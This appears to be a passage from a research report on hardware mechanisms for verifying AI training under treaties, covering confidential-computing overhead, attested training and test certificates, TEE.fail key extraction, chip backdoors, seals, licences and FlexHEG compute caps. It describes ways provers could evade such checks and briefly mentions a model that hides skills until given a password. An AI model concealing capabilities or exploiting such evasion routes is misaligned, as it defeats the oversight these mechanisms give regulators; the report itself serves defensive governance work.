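| In-house model, 41 billion weights, all active | Training in 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 13% |
| The same 41-billion-weight model | Training in 8-bit arithmetic | 8 | 24% |

The wide range has two main causes. First, each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the model Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 commands for each round of generated tokens, so confidential mode lengthened the round from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Second, standard software can leave the GPU waiting while each result travels back to the processor. The adapted software removes this wait too, so it runs at almost full speed.

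The second cause of the slowdown is the encryption of data that the GPUs exchange, which software cannot remove. It slows training more than answering users, because training requires constant exchange. Hopper avoided this slowdown because Nvidia dropped link encryption from its eight-GPU mode to improve performance. In Nvidia's own test of the newer B300, performance fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent when the model Qwen3.5-397B answered users. The company's headline figure of 98 per cent of normal performance is therefore close to its best result.

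The overhead is no serious obstacle when answering users, but in training it is near the 20 per cent that Shavit thought provers would be reluctant to accept. If the 13 per cent loss held at larger scale, a developer with 100,000 chips would need another 13,000 to finish a run in the same time. The loss could well be higher, because Asad and Grunseid measured neither traffic between servers nor the time that attestation adds at startup.

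### From approved firmware to a known training run

The GPU's 64 records describe its firmware, which is the same whether the chip trains a medical model or a forbidden one. None of them covers the model or the training data, so regulators would need certificates that describe the work itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes certificates for the amount of computation a run used, certificates for the type of work, and more detailed ones about the model or the data.

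Current hardware can produce such certificates with help from software. The processor measures the virtual machine's software before it starts, and its signed report has a field that this software can fill in later. A program inside the virtual machine can hash the training data, train the model, hash the result and put all the hashes in that field. The processor then signs them together with the measurement of the program that supplied them. If the verifier has read the program and found that it performs these steps correctly, the verifier has reason to believe the hashes.

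AICert, an open-source tool from the company Mithril Security, applies this idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company's *AICert tech overview* describes how the tool starts a rented machine with a fixed, public set of software. It hashes the starting model and data, runs the training and hashes the results. A virtual security module operated by the cloud provider then signs all the hashes together. The certificate also includes the amount of computation the run used, according to the company's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, but this figure comes from the training software, not from a meter in the chip.

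This arrangement suits a developer who wants to assure customers that nobody has tampered with a model. The cloud provider has no reason to lie about the run, so customers can accept its signature. The arrangement would not suit a treaty in which a large AI company or a government runs its own data centres, because the prover would also be the cloud provider and would control the module that signs the certificate.

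Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, a paper from January, rely on the hardware instead. Their system combines the signed report of an Intel processor with an attestation from an Nvidia H100. They also had to deal with datasets that are too large for the protected memory. Such a dataset stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could swap a record after the program had hashed it. Hashing each record at the moment of use would prevent this, but training reads the records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. They therefore multiply the hashes together:

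D = h(d₁ ∘ 1) × h(d₂ ∘ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∘ n) mod q

Here d₁ to dₙ are the records, each joined to its position in the dataset, h is a hash function that gives a number, and q is a large prime. The product D does not depend on the order in which training reads the records. If the operator swaps two records on the disk, each is joined to a different position, and D changes. A separate certificate can show that D and an ordinary hash describe the same dataset, which would let a verifier compare D with a hash the prover handed over before the run.

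The certificate for a training run holds hashes of the data, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights. It also includes the GPU's attestation and the random number from the request. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks, and confirmed that it meets their security goals. Their analysis assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware is trustworthy and that nobody attacks it physically.

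They compared each task with the same task on the same confidential machine without the certificates, so these figures do not include the cost of confidential mode itself:

| Task on one H100 | Without certificate | With certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights), data on disk | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Training GPT-2, data in protected memory | 402 minutes | 402 minutes |
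| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a general knowledge test, questions on disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B answering a session of 50 questions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B answering a single question | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |

The single question takes so much longer because the program spends about 27 seconds hashing, almost all of it on the model's weights. In a longer session, it hashes the weights only once. Certifying dataset preparation is also slow because the program does little with each record besides hashing it, but the developer can reuse the certificate whenever it uses the data.

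This method takes far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, and it avoids inexact replays because the certificate comes from the original run. However, the verifier has to trust two chipmakers. No one has shown that the method works for large training runs. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained only a very small model on one GPU and left training across many machines to future work.

### A certificate that a model passed a test

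Suppose a law requires a model to score below 20 per cent on a test of dangerous biological skills before its developer may release it. The system of Chantasantitam and colleagues has a certificate for this purpose. It contains hashes of the model, of the test questions and of the score, along with the GPU's attestation. Several parties vouch for different parts of the claim:

| Part of the claim | Who vouches for it | What the verifier must still trust |
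|---|---|---|
| A genuine GPU in confidential mode did the calculation | The GPU | Nvidia's keys, firmware and list of correct hashes |
| The agreed test program ran in a protected virtual machine | The processor | Intel's hardware and keys |
| This model got this score on these questions | The test program | Its own review of the program |
| A score below 20 per cent means that the model is safe enough to release | Nobody | The designers of the test |

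The weights, the questions and the model's answers can all stay secret. The two sides could first confirm which program would run, then each send its encrypted material to the protected machine, without the prover seeing the questions or the verifier seeing the weights. The trusted cluster protects these secrets with guards and walls, but here the chips have to protect them by themselves.

The score, however, does not stay secret even if the certificate contains only its hash. A test of 100 questions has 101 possible scores, and anyone can hash them all to find the match. In this case the law requires the score anyway, but a prover can't rely on a hash to hide a number with few possible values. Anyone can also hash a published model and compare the hashes to see whether a developer has used it.

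The certificate would be just as valid for a model that hides its skills until it receives a password, the trick Harack and colleagues describe. The certificate proves that the program recorded the model's answers correctly, but finding the hidden skills would require a better test.

### Work that no certificate covers

With AICert or Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, the prover chooses when to request a certificate, so it can train a forbidden model without requesting one. The H100's confidential mode is also optional, and Nvidia lets the host machine's software turn it on or off. The owner could restart the chips in ordinary mode, use them for a secret project for a month, then switch confidential mode back on and pass every check, because an attestation describes only the chip's current state.

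Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates that would close this gap. Whenever a prover starts a job, it would declare whether the job is training or use of a model, and where in memory the weights and data will be. Firmware that the prover cannot switch off would check the declaration, or log the evidence for a later check, and sign a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to make sure that the prover hands over every certificate:

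- The chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued. If the count stands at 50 and the prover presents 48, two are missing.
- Each certificate could state how much chip time the job took. The verifier would add up these times and compare the total with the time that all the prover's chips were running.
- The chip could restrict its own functions until the verifier confirmed that it had received the latest certificate.

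All of these need a secure boot that the owner cannot disable without leaving traces. Baker and colleagues note that hardware often lets its owner turn secure boot off, and that manufacturers who tried to remove this option have left exploitable flaws. A counter on the chip could advance whenever the chip ran without the approved firmware. A cluster might contain some chips that keep no records at all, so the monitored chips would have to check that neighbouring chips follow the same rules.

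Even a complete set of certificates would not show what the code does. A certificate ties a model to the exact code and data that produced it, but Mithril Security warns that users have to examine both themselves. Baker and colleagues describe code that appears to train a model but only copies finished weights hidden in the supposed training data. A prover could train a forbidden model on unmonitored chips, run this code on a monitored one and receive a genuine certificate for a false training history. Detecting this is an open problem. Somebody would have to read the code or test whether it behaves as training should. Baker and colleagues suggest, as one test, checking whether data move between the chips in the expected pattern.

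A test certificate also applies only to the model that took the test, so a developer could pass with one model and serve customers another. Chantasantitam and colleagues also offer a certificate for answers, with hashes of the question, the answer and the model. If its model hash matches the one in the test certificate, the same weights produced the answer and the test result. Certification added about 13 per cent to the time of their 50-question session. But a session is certified only if somebody requests it, so a regulator would have to request certificates at random or require them for all sessions. A developer would also need a new test certificate after every model update, because the hashes would no longer match.

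### Weight snapshots on existing chips

Nvidia would almost certainly have to write and sign new firmware before its current chips could take the weight snapshots that Shavit proposed. None of the functions that Gu and colleagues or Nertney and Mandakolathur describe saves copies of the weights at random moments, and secure boot prevents anyone but Nvidia from adding a function that does. The hardware already has some of the parts needed, including a signing key and engines that encrypt data leaving protected memory. Some of the firmware comes with Nvidia's driver, so the company could probably add the new function to existing chips through a software update.

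A cooperative developer would not have to wait for Nvidia. The program in the virtual machine controls the training, so it could save and hash the weights at random moments, and the processor would sign the hashes. This would be enough for a first trial, but it would cover only machines whose owners had chosen to load the program.

Confidential mode would also make each snapshot slower. Copying all 183 GB of a B200's usable memory at 10 GB per second takes about 18 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds for an H100 in ordinary mode. If each of 10,000 chips took a snapshot every ten days on average and the others had to wait each time, the run would lose about 21 per cent of its time. With one snapshot per chip every hundred days, the loss would be about 2 per cent.

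## Physical attacks on attestation and the problem of untrusted chipmakers

Confidential computing certificates depend on secret keys inside the prover's processors. Intel, AMD and Nvidia assumed that the data centre's operator would keep intruders away from the hardware, but under a treaty the operator itself could open a server, keep it in a laboratory for months and then throw it away.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

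Researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing in the autumn of 2025. All three use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory, so the attacker needs access to the machine but does not have to open a chip. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard, and Battering RAM's device cost about $50. TEE.fail was the first to work with DDR5, which current servers use. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. *TEE.fail*, the team's own summary (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), states that earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

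| Product | What it is meant to protect | What the TEE.fail team achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX, on fifth-generation Xeon processors | A program (SGX) or a whole virtual machine (TDX) | Extraction of the key behind attestation from a fully updated machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP, on Zen 5 EPYC processors | A whole virtual machine | Extraction of signing keys from software inside the protected machine |
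| Nvidia confidential computing | AI work on a GPU | AI work that ran without protection but still passed attestation |

The attack exploits a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier memory encryption for personal computers could protect only 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel adopted a simpler scheme that always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise when a value recurs.

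An attacker with a key from one Intel machine can sign a false report about any software on any processor. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it came from another. A prover that could do both could forge the training certificates of Chantasantitam and colleagues, which rely on a signed report from an Intel processor. It could train a model on pathogen data and present a certificate with the hashes of a medical dataset, or certify a safety score the model never achieved. A verifier who also replayed parts of the run might still detect the forgery.

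TEE.fail did not extract a key from the GPU itself. Weight snapshots that the GPU hashed and signed would therefore remain secure against this attack, although no current Nvidia firmware produces them. But the attack weakens Shavit's assumption that an attacker with unlimited physical access usually damages the chip. The attacker places a device outside the processor and can remove it afterwards, so an inspector who later examined only the chips would probably find nothing wrong.

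### How the chipmakers responded

Intel told the researchers that no update could change the encryption in its current processors. AMD announced in a security bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (28 October 2025), that it planned no fix because SEV-SNP is not meant to resist physical attacks. Nvidia takes a similar position, and could not fix the problem alone. Gu and colleagues explain that the confidential virtual machine on the Intel or AMD processor controls the GPU's configuration, so anyone who breaks into that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

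The manufacturers consistently treat these attacks as out of scope, but many customers had expected more protection. The press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticised exaggerated promises by large and small companies that use the technology. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone anywhere join with a machine that passes attestation, even though the manufacturers rely on the operator to guard the hardware.

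By 2026 several of these networks had begun to check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only listed processors in places known to be guarded. Both remedies make security depend again on whoever guards the building, and under a treaty the guards would have to include someone the verifier trusts. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack itself to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

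TEE.fail follows other failures in hardware security. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Hardware security academics told them that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products before release. By contrast, iPhones have become much harder to break into since the mid-2010s. But manufacturers cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

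### Functions that the maker could hide

The prover has a different reason to distrust the chip. The chip's manufacturer, or a government with influence over the manufacturer, might have built in a hidden function. Engineers call such a function a hardware backdoor, and a malicious change to the circuits a hardware Trojan. Either might send data out, disable the chip on command or switch off its security checks when a secret signal arrives. A Trojan can stay inactive until it receives the signal, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

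The simplest way for a supplier to undermine attestation requires no change to the chip's circuits. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain research group Flashbots, points out that users must trust the attestation service not to issue false certificates and everyone in the supply chain not to keep a copy of the chip's key. Someone with a copy could run any program on an ordinary computer and sign a report that it ran on secure hardware. Inspecting the chip, even with a perfect microscope, would not reveal that the key had been copied, because the chip would be exactly as designed.

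A chip's circuits can be altered during design, fabrication, or the final stage of assembly, testing and packaging, according to *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The survey describes design as particularly vulnerable because companies license ready-made circuit blocks from others and rely on outside design software. Moving factories home would help only partly. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* warned that foreign governments could also recruit spies in a domestic factory.

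Nobody knows how common hardware Trojans are. *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (Schneier on Security, 2018) quotes researchers who knew of none reported in practice and who proposed one that would be extremely hard to see. It alters the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor conducts, without changing the chip's visible shapes. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has built one.

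### Comparing a finished chip with its design

To look for a Trojan, an inspector can photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. A modern chip has up to 100 layers, with details far too small for an ordinary microscope. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact either require a particle accelerator or show too little detail. The practical method is to grind or etch the layers away and image them with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

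Puschner and colleagues tested this method in 2023 on four chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The comparison covered standard cells, the small ready-made logic circuits from which designers assemble a chip. The researchers created 40 mismatches between the chips and their designs by swapping a few cells, and the analysts found 37. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip.

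In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to find out whether poor images or the cells themselves had caused the misses. They compared the positions of the vertical connections in each cell and averaged over many copies to remove noise. Their method found every exchanged cell at all four sizes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

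That perfect score applies only to exchanges that nobody had chosen to be hard to detect. At every size, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. Most of these pairs give opposite outputs, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. The team found more such pairs at 28 nanometres and concluded that the cells' design was the main cause, so sharper images of the same kind would not solve the problem.

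They then used these pairs to design a working backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. The backdoor gives an ordinary program privileges that the processor should deny, and the images would not reveal the change. To insert it, an attacker would need only access to the files on their way to the factory, or one accomplice inside the factory.

Designers can prevent this trick by leaving out the look-alike cells, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. Imaging that shows dopants could also tell some of these cells apart, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. They did not consider a factory that changes its manufacturing process, and they see no practical defence against an attacker with unlimited control over production. The H100, with 80 billion transistors and features much smaller than 28 nanometres, would be harder to inspect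 than any of the four chips.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the known attacks and countermeasures from design to production and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that this conclusion concerns a highly capable adversary. The attacks include malicious licensed circuit blocks, altered dopants and the substitution of a whole piece of silicon during packaging, none of which can be repaired once the chips are in use. The survey recommends several overlapping checks by neutral bodies, with the strictest reserved for the chips where an attack would do the most harm.

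### American chips, Chinese chips

Suppose the United States wants to verify a Chinese data centre full of Nvidia chips. It can ask Nvidia for the correct firmware hashes and certificates, so its main fear is that the Chinese owner has extracted a key. China worries instead that an American company has hidden something in the chips, and its regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. If the data centre switched to Huawei chips, China's worry would largely disappear, but the American one would grow. An American verifier would have to rely on Huawei's keys, firmware and certificates, and the Chinese government could order Huawei to sign false ones.

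A hidden function that deceives a verifier only has to help the chip's owner, who controls the building and will not report anything odd, whereas one that spies on the owner has to get information past the owner's network defences. A prover with foreign chips can disconnect them from the internet and monitor the cables, which leaves sabotage as the main risk. A verifier has no comparable defence against foreign chips in a foreign building, so Chinese-made chips in China are the harder case for an American verifier, as American-made chips in the United States are for a Chinese one.

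Inspection also involves a trade-off between security and transparency. To compare a chip with its design, an inspector needs the design, which is one of the manufacturer's most valuable secrets. Neither Nvidia nor Huawei would willingly give its layouts to a laboratory in the other's country. Ilhan and colleagues propose ways to share data while protecting such secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting only the security parts of the chip, which would require the manufacturer to disclose less.

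### Open designs and destructive sampling

A root of trust can be small enough for both sides to study. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started, is an open-source block that manufacturers can build into larger chips. Anyone can check either design for flaws. If both sides used the same one, neither would have to reveal much about the rest of its chip.

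However, openness protects only the design stage. Dorschel and colleagues built their hidden backdoor for Ibex, OpenTitan's main processor, so a public design can still come back from the factory with an invisible change. Someone also has to put the secret key into each chip and sign the firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who distrusts the manufacturer could take over approving firmware. The prover would then have to trust the verifier not to approve firmware that spies on it, so both sides would probably want to read and sign each version.

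To check what the factory produced, the two sides could pick chips at random and take them apart. If a share f of the chips is altered and the examination always recognises an altered one, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy | Value at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $0.9 million |
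| 1 in 100 | 299 | $9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $90 million |

The laboratory work would cost extra, but the sums are modest for a treaty that covers data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Sampling works best against the most dangerous attack, a change to an entire production run, but it depends on the examination recognising an altered chip. If the examination misses half of the altered chips, inspectors need to sample about twice as many. If the change is invisible in the images, no sample is large enough. Ibex processors with the backdoor described by Dorschel and colleagues, for example, would pass the examination even if inspectors sampled a thousand of them.

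Inspecting one chip layer by layer might also take a laboratory months. Baker and colleagues propose taking many copies of the chip and imaging a different layer of each at the same time, which is faster but uses up more chips and equipment. They list the next step, an automatic check of whether the images match the published design, as an open research problem.

Reprogrammable chips partly avoid the problem of untrusted chipmakers because their owner loads the circuit after delivery. A saboteur in the factory cannot know in advance what to attack, apart from a few fixed parts such as the external connections. Cankaya and colleagues favour these chips for small verification devices. Reprogrammable chips could not replace the AI chips themselves, which are fast because their circuits are fixed in silicon.

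### Seals, enclosures and redundant circuits

The defender can aim for one of two standards against an owner who opens the machine. A tamper-evident device, such as a server with a numbered seal across its lid, shows visible traces after interference. A tamper-proof device is meant to resist interference or disable itself. For example, a sealed box can have sensors in its walls and erase its keys when someone drills into it.

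TEE.fail indicates that the seal or box has to enclose the whole server, including the memory, and that the server's cables need protection as well. A seal on the GPU alone would have missed the attack, because the device sat next to the main processor's memory.

A few developers are working on tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite one such project, TamperSec. No independent test results for an enclosure around a complete AI server appear to be public, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the design of such enclosures as an open challenge. These enclosures are also harder to seal than a payment terminal because they have to let out several kilowatts of heat and admit fast network cables.

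*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the resistance into the chip. Thousands of independent security blocks would each check a signed licence before letting their part of the chip work, so an attacker would have to defeat a very large number of them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the transistors in an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure the circuits' power use or disturb their voltage. Redundancy also gives little protection against a design error, because every block would contain it.

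### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that a treaty does not need tamper-proof chips if tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find later. He divides attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid a rule will mostly look for software flaws, which current methods can address. Well-funded groups outside government can attempt some physical attacks, so the protection has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, and no affordable protection will stop them. But they would have to alter each chip separately, which Ansari considers economically implausible for the thousands of chips that a large training run needs.

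Nuclear safeguards are the model for putting seals on computers. The seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency are meant to alert other governments in time to respond if a state removes material from a store, though they cannot stop the removal. Checking seals on a computer also reveals little about its work. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about what it computes. A state that would never show its code might therefore accept regular seal inspections.

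The argument is persuasive only if several conditions hold. First, cheating must require the prover to tamper with many machines. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, and the prover wants false reports from 500 of the 12,500 servers. If it has to open all 500, inspectors who check 74 servers at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If a key from one opened server can sign for the other 499, the same 74 checks have only a 0.6 per cent chance of finding that server. TEE.fail made it possible to cheat with a single key, because the stolen key worked for reports on any processor. The verifier can prevent this by recording which key belongs to which server and rejecting any report signed with the wrong one, much as the blockchain networks now do with their lists of approved processors.

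Inspectors must also seal the machines before the prover has been alone with them, because a key extracted earlier would still work after the sealing. Existing chips would need new keys, if their design allows it, or some other check, while new chips could travel from the factory under seal.

Repairs would constantly break seals. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's training of Llama 3 that hardware fails unexpectedly about once in 50,000 GPU-hours, which means 48 times a day in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. Not every failure requires a technician to open a server, but even ten openings a day would give a cheating prover plenty of excuses for broken seals. Cameras or resident inspectors would have to monitor the repairs. Tamper-proof boxes would be worse than seals here, because a box that erased its keys during an honest repair would make the server useless to its owner.

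Inspections also have to be frequent, because a training run may take only a few months and an annual check could find broken seals long after the prover had finished its model. Monthly checks of 74 servers would be a light burden for one data centre, and the verifier could add more at short notice if its intelligence agencies reported something suspicious.

Seals cannot reveal a function that the maker hid before delivery, because nobody has tampered with the machine since. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, since one change can spread through a whole production run. Seals could therefore be enough for an American verifier who checks Nvidia chips in China, once someone has built and tested them. For Huawei chips, the verifier would also have to inspect the manufacturing, or collect evidence with equipment that Huawei did not make.

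## FlexHEG, a second processor that watches and restricts the chip

Attestation and weight snapshots produce evidence about what a chip has done, but neither can restrict what it does. Since 2024, researchers have proposed hardware that could do both. The simplest designs add an expiring licence to the chip's firmware. The most ambitious, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a separate processor between each AI chip and the network.

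### Licences that expire

The earliest of these designs were meant mainly to enforce export controls. Once smugglers have moved a chip to a country that may not buy it, the seller can no longer control it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a security module for all high-performance data-centre chips. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required it, the chip had a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

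Kulp and colleagues at RAND, another American research organisation, made a similar proposal the same year, called offline licensing. It needs no internet connection, because the licence can reach the chip on a storage device. Petrie worked out a version for existing hardware in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024). Each licence is a small signed file that contains a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), the identity of one chip and a licence number. The chip uses it as follows:

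1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for an unused licence in permanent memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, which blocks forged licences. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than the last one, so the owner cannot share or reuse it.
3. It adds the licensed clock cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as the chip works, and halts the chip when none are left.

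*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a regulator could use the same system to enforce a pause in AI development by ceasing to issue licences. Nobody would need to find the chips or send them a signal, but the pause would begin only when the current licences ran out. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, an unlicensed chip would keep running at 1 per cent of its normal performance, so the owner of 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000.

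Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock some functions of a processor, is a commercial precedent. However, Intel's customers have far less reason to break the lock than a state that wants a forbidden model. An attacker could tamper with the meter that counts cycles or the function that slows the chip, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that switching off the power might make this easier.

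A licence also limits how much a chip computes, whatever the computation is for. If a regulator licensed 10,000 H100s for a month, the owner could use them all for one large model or divide them among a thousand small ones.

### Limits on how many chips can work together

RAND's second proposal, the Fixed Set, would restrict the size of a training run more directly. The manufacturer would assemble a pod of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with anything outside. Aarne and his co-authors discuss a limit of 1 GB per second for traffic leaving the pod. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes an adjustable version, in which each chip checks the identities of the chips it connects to and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips allowed to connect. Encrypted links would make this easier to enforce, because whoever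 controls the keys decides which chips can read each other's data. Nvidia's Blackwell chips now have the encryption hardware, but no regulator controls the keys.

Both versions are weak against a developer who trains copies of a model in separate pods and exchanges only averaged updates, because a few compromised chips could then link many uncompromised ones. Rahman's simulated network of small sites needed only ordinary internet connections, and a limit of 1 GB per second is eight times the speed of a gigabit connection. A limit low enough to prevent such training might also obstruct lawful scientific computing. Ansari found no published calculation of a limit that would prevent the training without obstructing the science, and rates restrictions built into chips as speculative. Pods would also need a secure way to replace broken chips.

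### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

FlexHEG began as an idea of David "davidad" Dalrymple, who worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), developed the idea. ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, published in 2025. The first part is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple.

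The design has two components. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip, signs statements about its work and can block work that breaks the rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors and the memory, so the owner cannot reach the connections between them. All data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them so that only an approved device can read them. The guarantee processor's design and software would be open to inspection, since both sides of a treaty would have to trust it.

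In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think the best place for the guarantee processor is the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the cluster. Other companies could build this component, which would reduce dependence on the AI chip's maker. For example, an American verifier could rely on a controller that both governments had inspected, even if the AI chip behind it came from Huawei. Installing it in large data centres would still require help from the chip designers or the operators.

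The network traffic alone does not show what the chip calculates, so Petrie and Aarne want the developer's software to declare each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of these operations and compare the results. They specify a processor about as fast as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, so it could repeat at most roughly one operation in 200. It would read the results from the AI chip's memory, and Petrie and Aarne have not yet established how easily an attacker could falsify what it reads.

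The declarations could also be too large to keep. Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip starts ten operations per second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe, which comes to 1 GB per second for a cluster of 100,000 chips. But one small model in Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell benchmarks needed about 41,000 commands per second. If each command needed its own description, the same cluster would produce about 4 TB per second. Most of these commands repeat, so software could compress the record heavily, but FlexHEG's developers would first have to test this on real workloads.

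### Following a compute cap through the device

A cap on training compute avoids this problem, because each guarantee processor can keep a running count instead of a full record. Suppose that a treaty limits every model to 10^26 FLOP. The count has to include all the work that could have influenced the model, or a developer could train it in several runs and report each as a separate project. Petrie and Aarne describe this procedure:

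1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. Each guarantee processor gives its chip a new session number and sets the chip's count to zero. It then counts the chip's operations, for example with performance counters or by reading the programs the chip runs.
3. It keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data in its own chip. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches the whole log.
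4. The guarantee processor at the other end merges this log with its own. It adds entries for chips that are new to it. Where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the larger count.

If L(c) is the count for chip c in the receiver's log and M(c) is the count in the log that arrives, the new entry is

L′(c) = max(L(c), M(c))

The compute behind a piece of data is at most the sum of all the entries. The separate entries prevent double counting, as an example from Petrie and Aarne shows. Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back:

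| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000 FLOP, which is correct. If each chip kept only one total, A would add the 3,000 that B reported to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

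Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be 28 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange. But chips also send many smaller messages during training, and attaching 28 MB to each could slow a run considerably. One guarantee processor for each server of eight chips would reduce the log to 3.5 MB, and processors along the route could combine entries. Ansari notes that the published literature does not cover the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor.

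The count includes everything a chip has done since it was last switched on, so developers would have to restart their chips between unrelated projects. It can also miss work whose results never leave a chip, such as failed attempts at a problem in reinforcement learning.

The hardest part is handling data that enter from outside. A developer could stop just below the cap, save the weights, and load them into a new cluster as if they were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor logs the hash and size of incoming data. If the data come with a certificate from another FlexHEG device, the compute used to produce them is added to the new total. For other data, the developer would need an auditor's confirmation that humans produced them, or proof that the same hash existed some months earlier.

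The delay would slow down any attempt to build a large model from a series of permitted runs. With a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months plus the time for the runs. Petrie and Aarne give a minimum of 30 months. The system could admit small amounts of unexplained data without delay, as long as it tracked their total.

When the developer exports the finished weights, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log. The full log would reveal how many chips took part and how much each of them did, which a competitor could use to estimate the efficiency of the run. The verifier doesn't need these details, so the processors can instead combine their entries and sign a statement that training the model took less than 10^26 FLOP. They could also certify that no model above the limit had ever been trained on a particular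 set of chips, so that the developer couldn't hide such a run.

### Reporting a violation and blocking it

A device that only reports would let the run continue past 10^26 FLOP, but the developer could no longer obtain a certificate of compliance. A device that blocks would stop passing data between the chips when the count reached the limit. Both devices need nearly the same counting hardware, but blocking requires much stronger protection.

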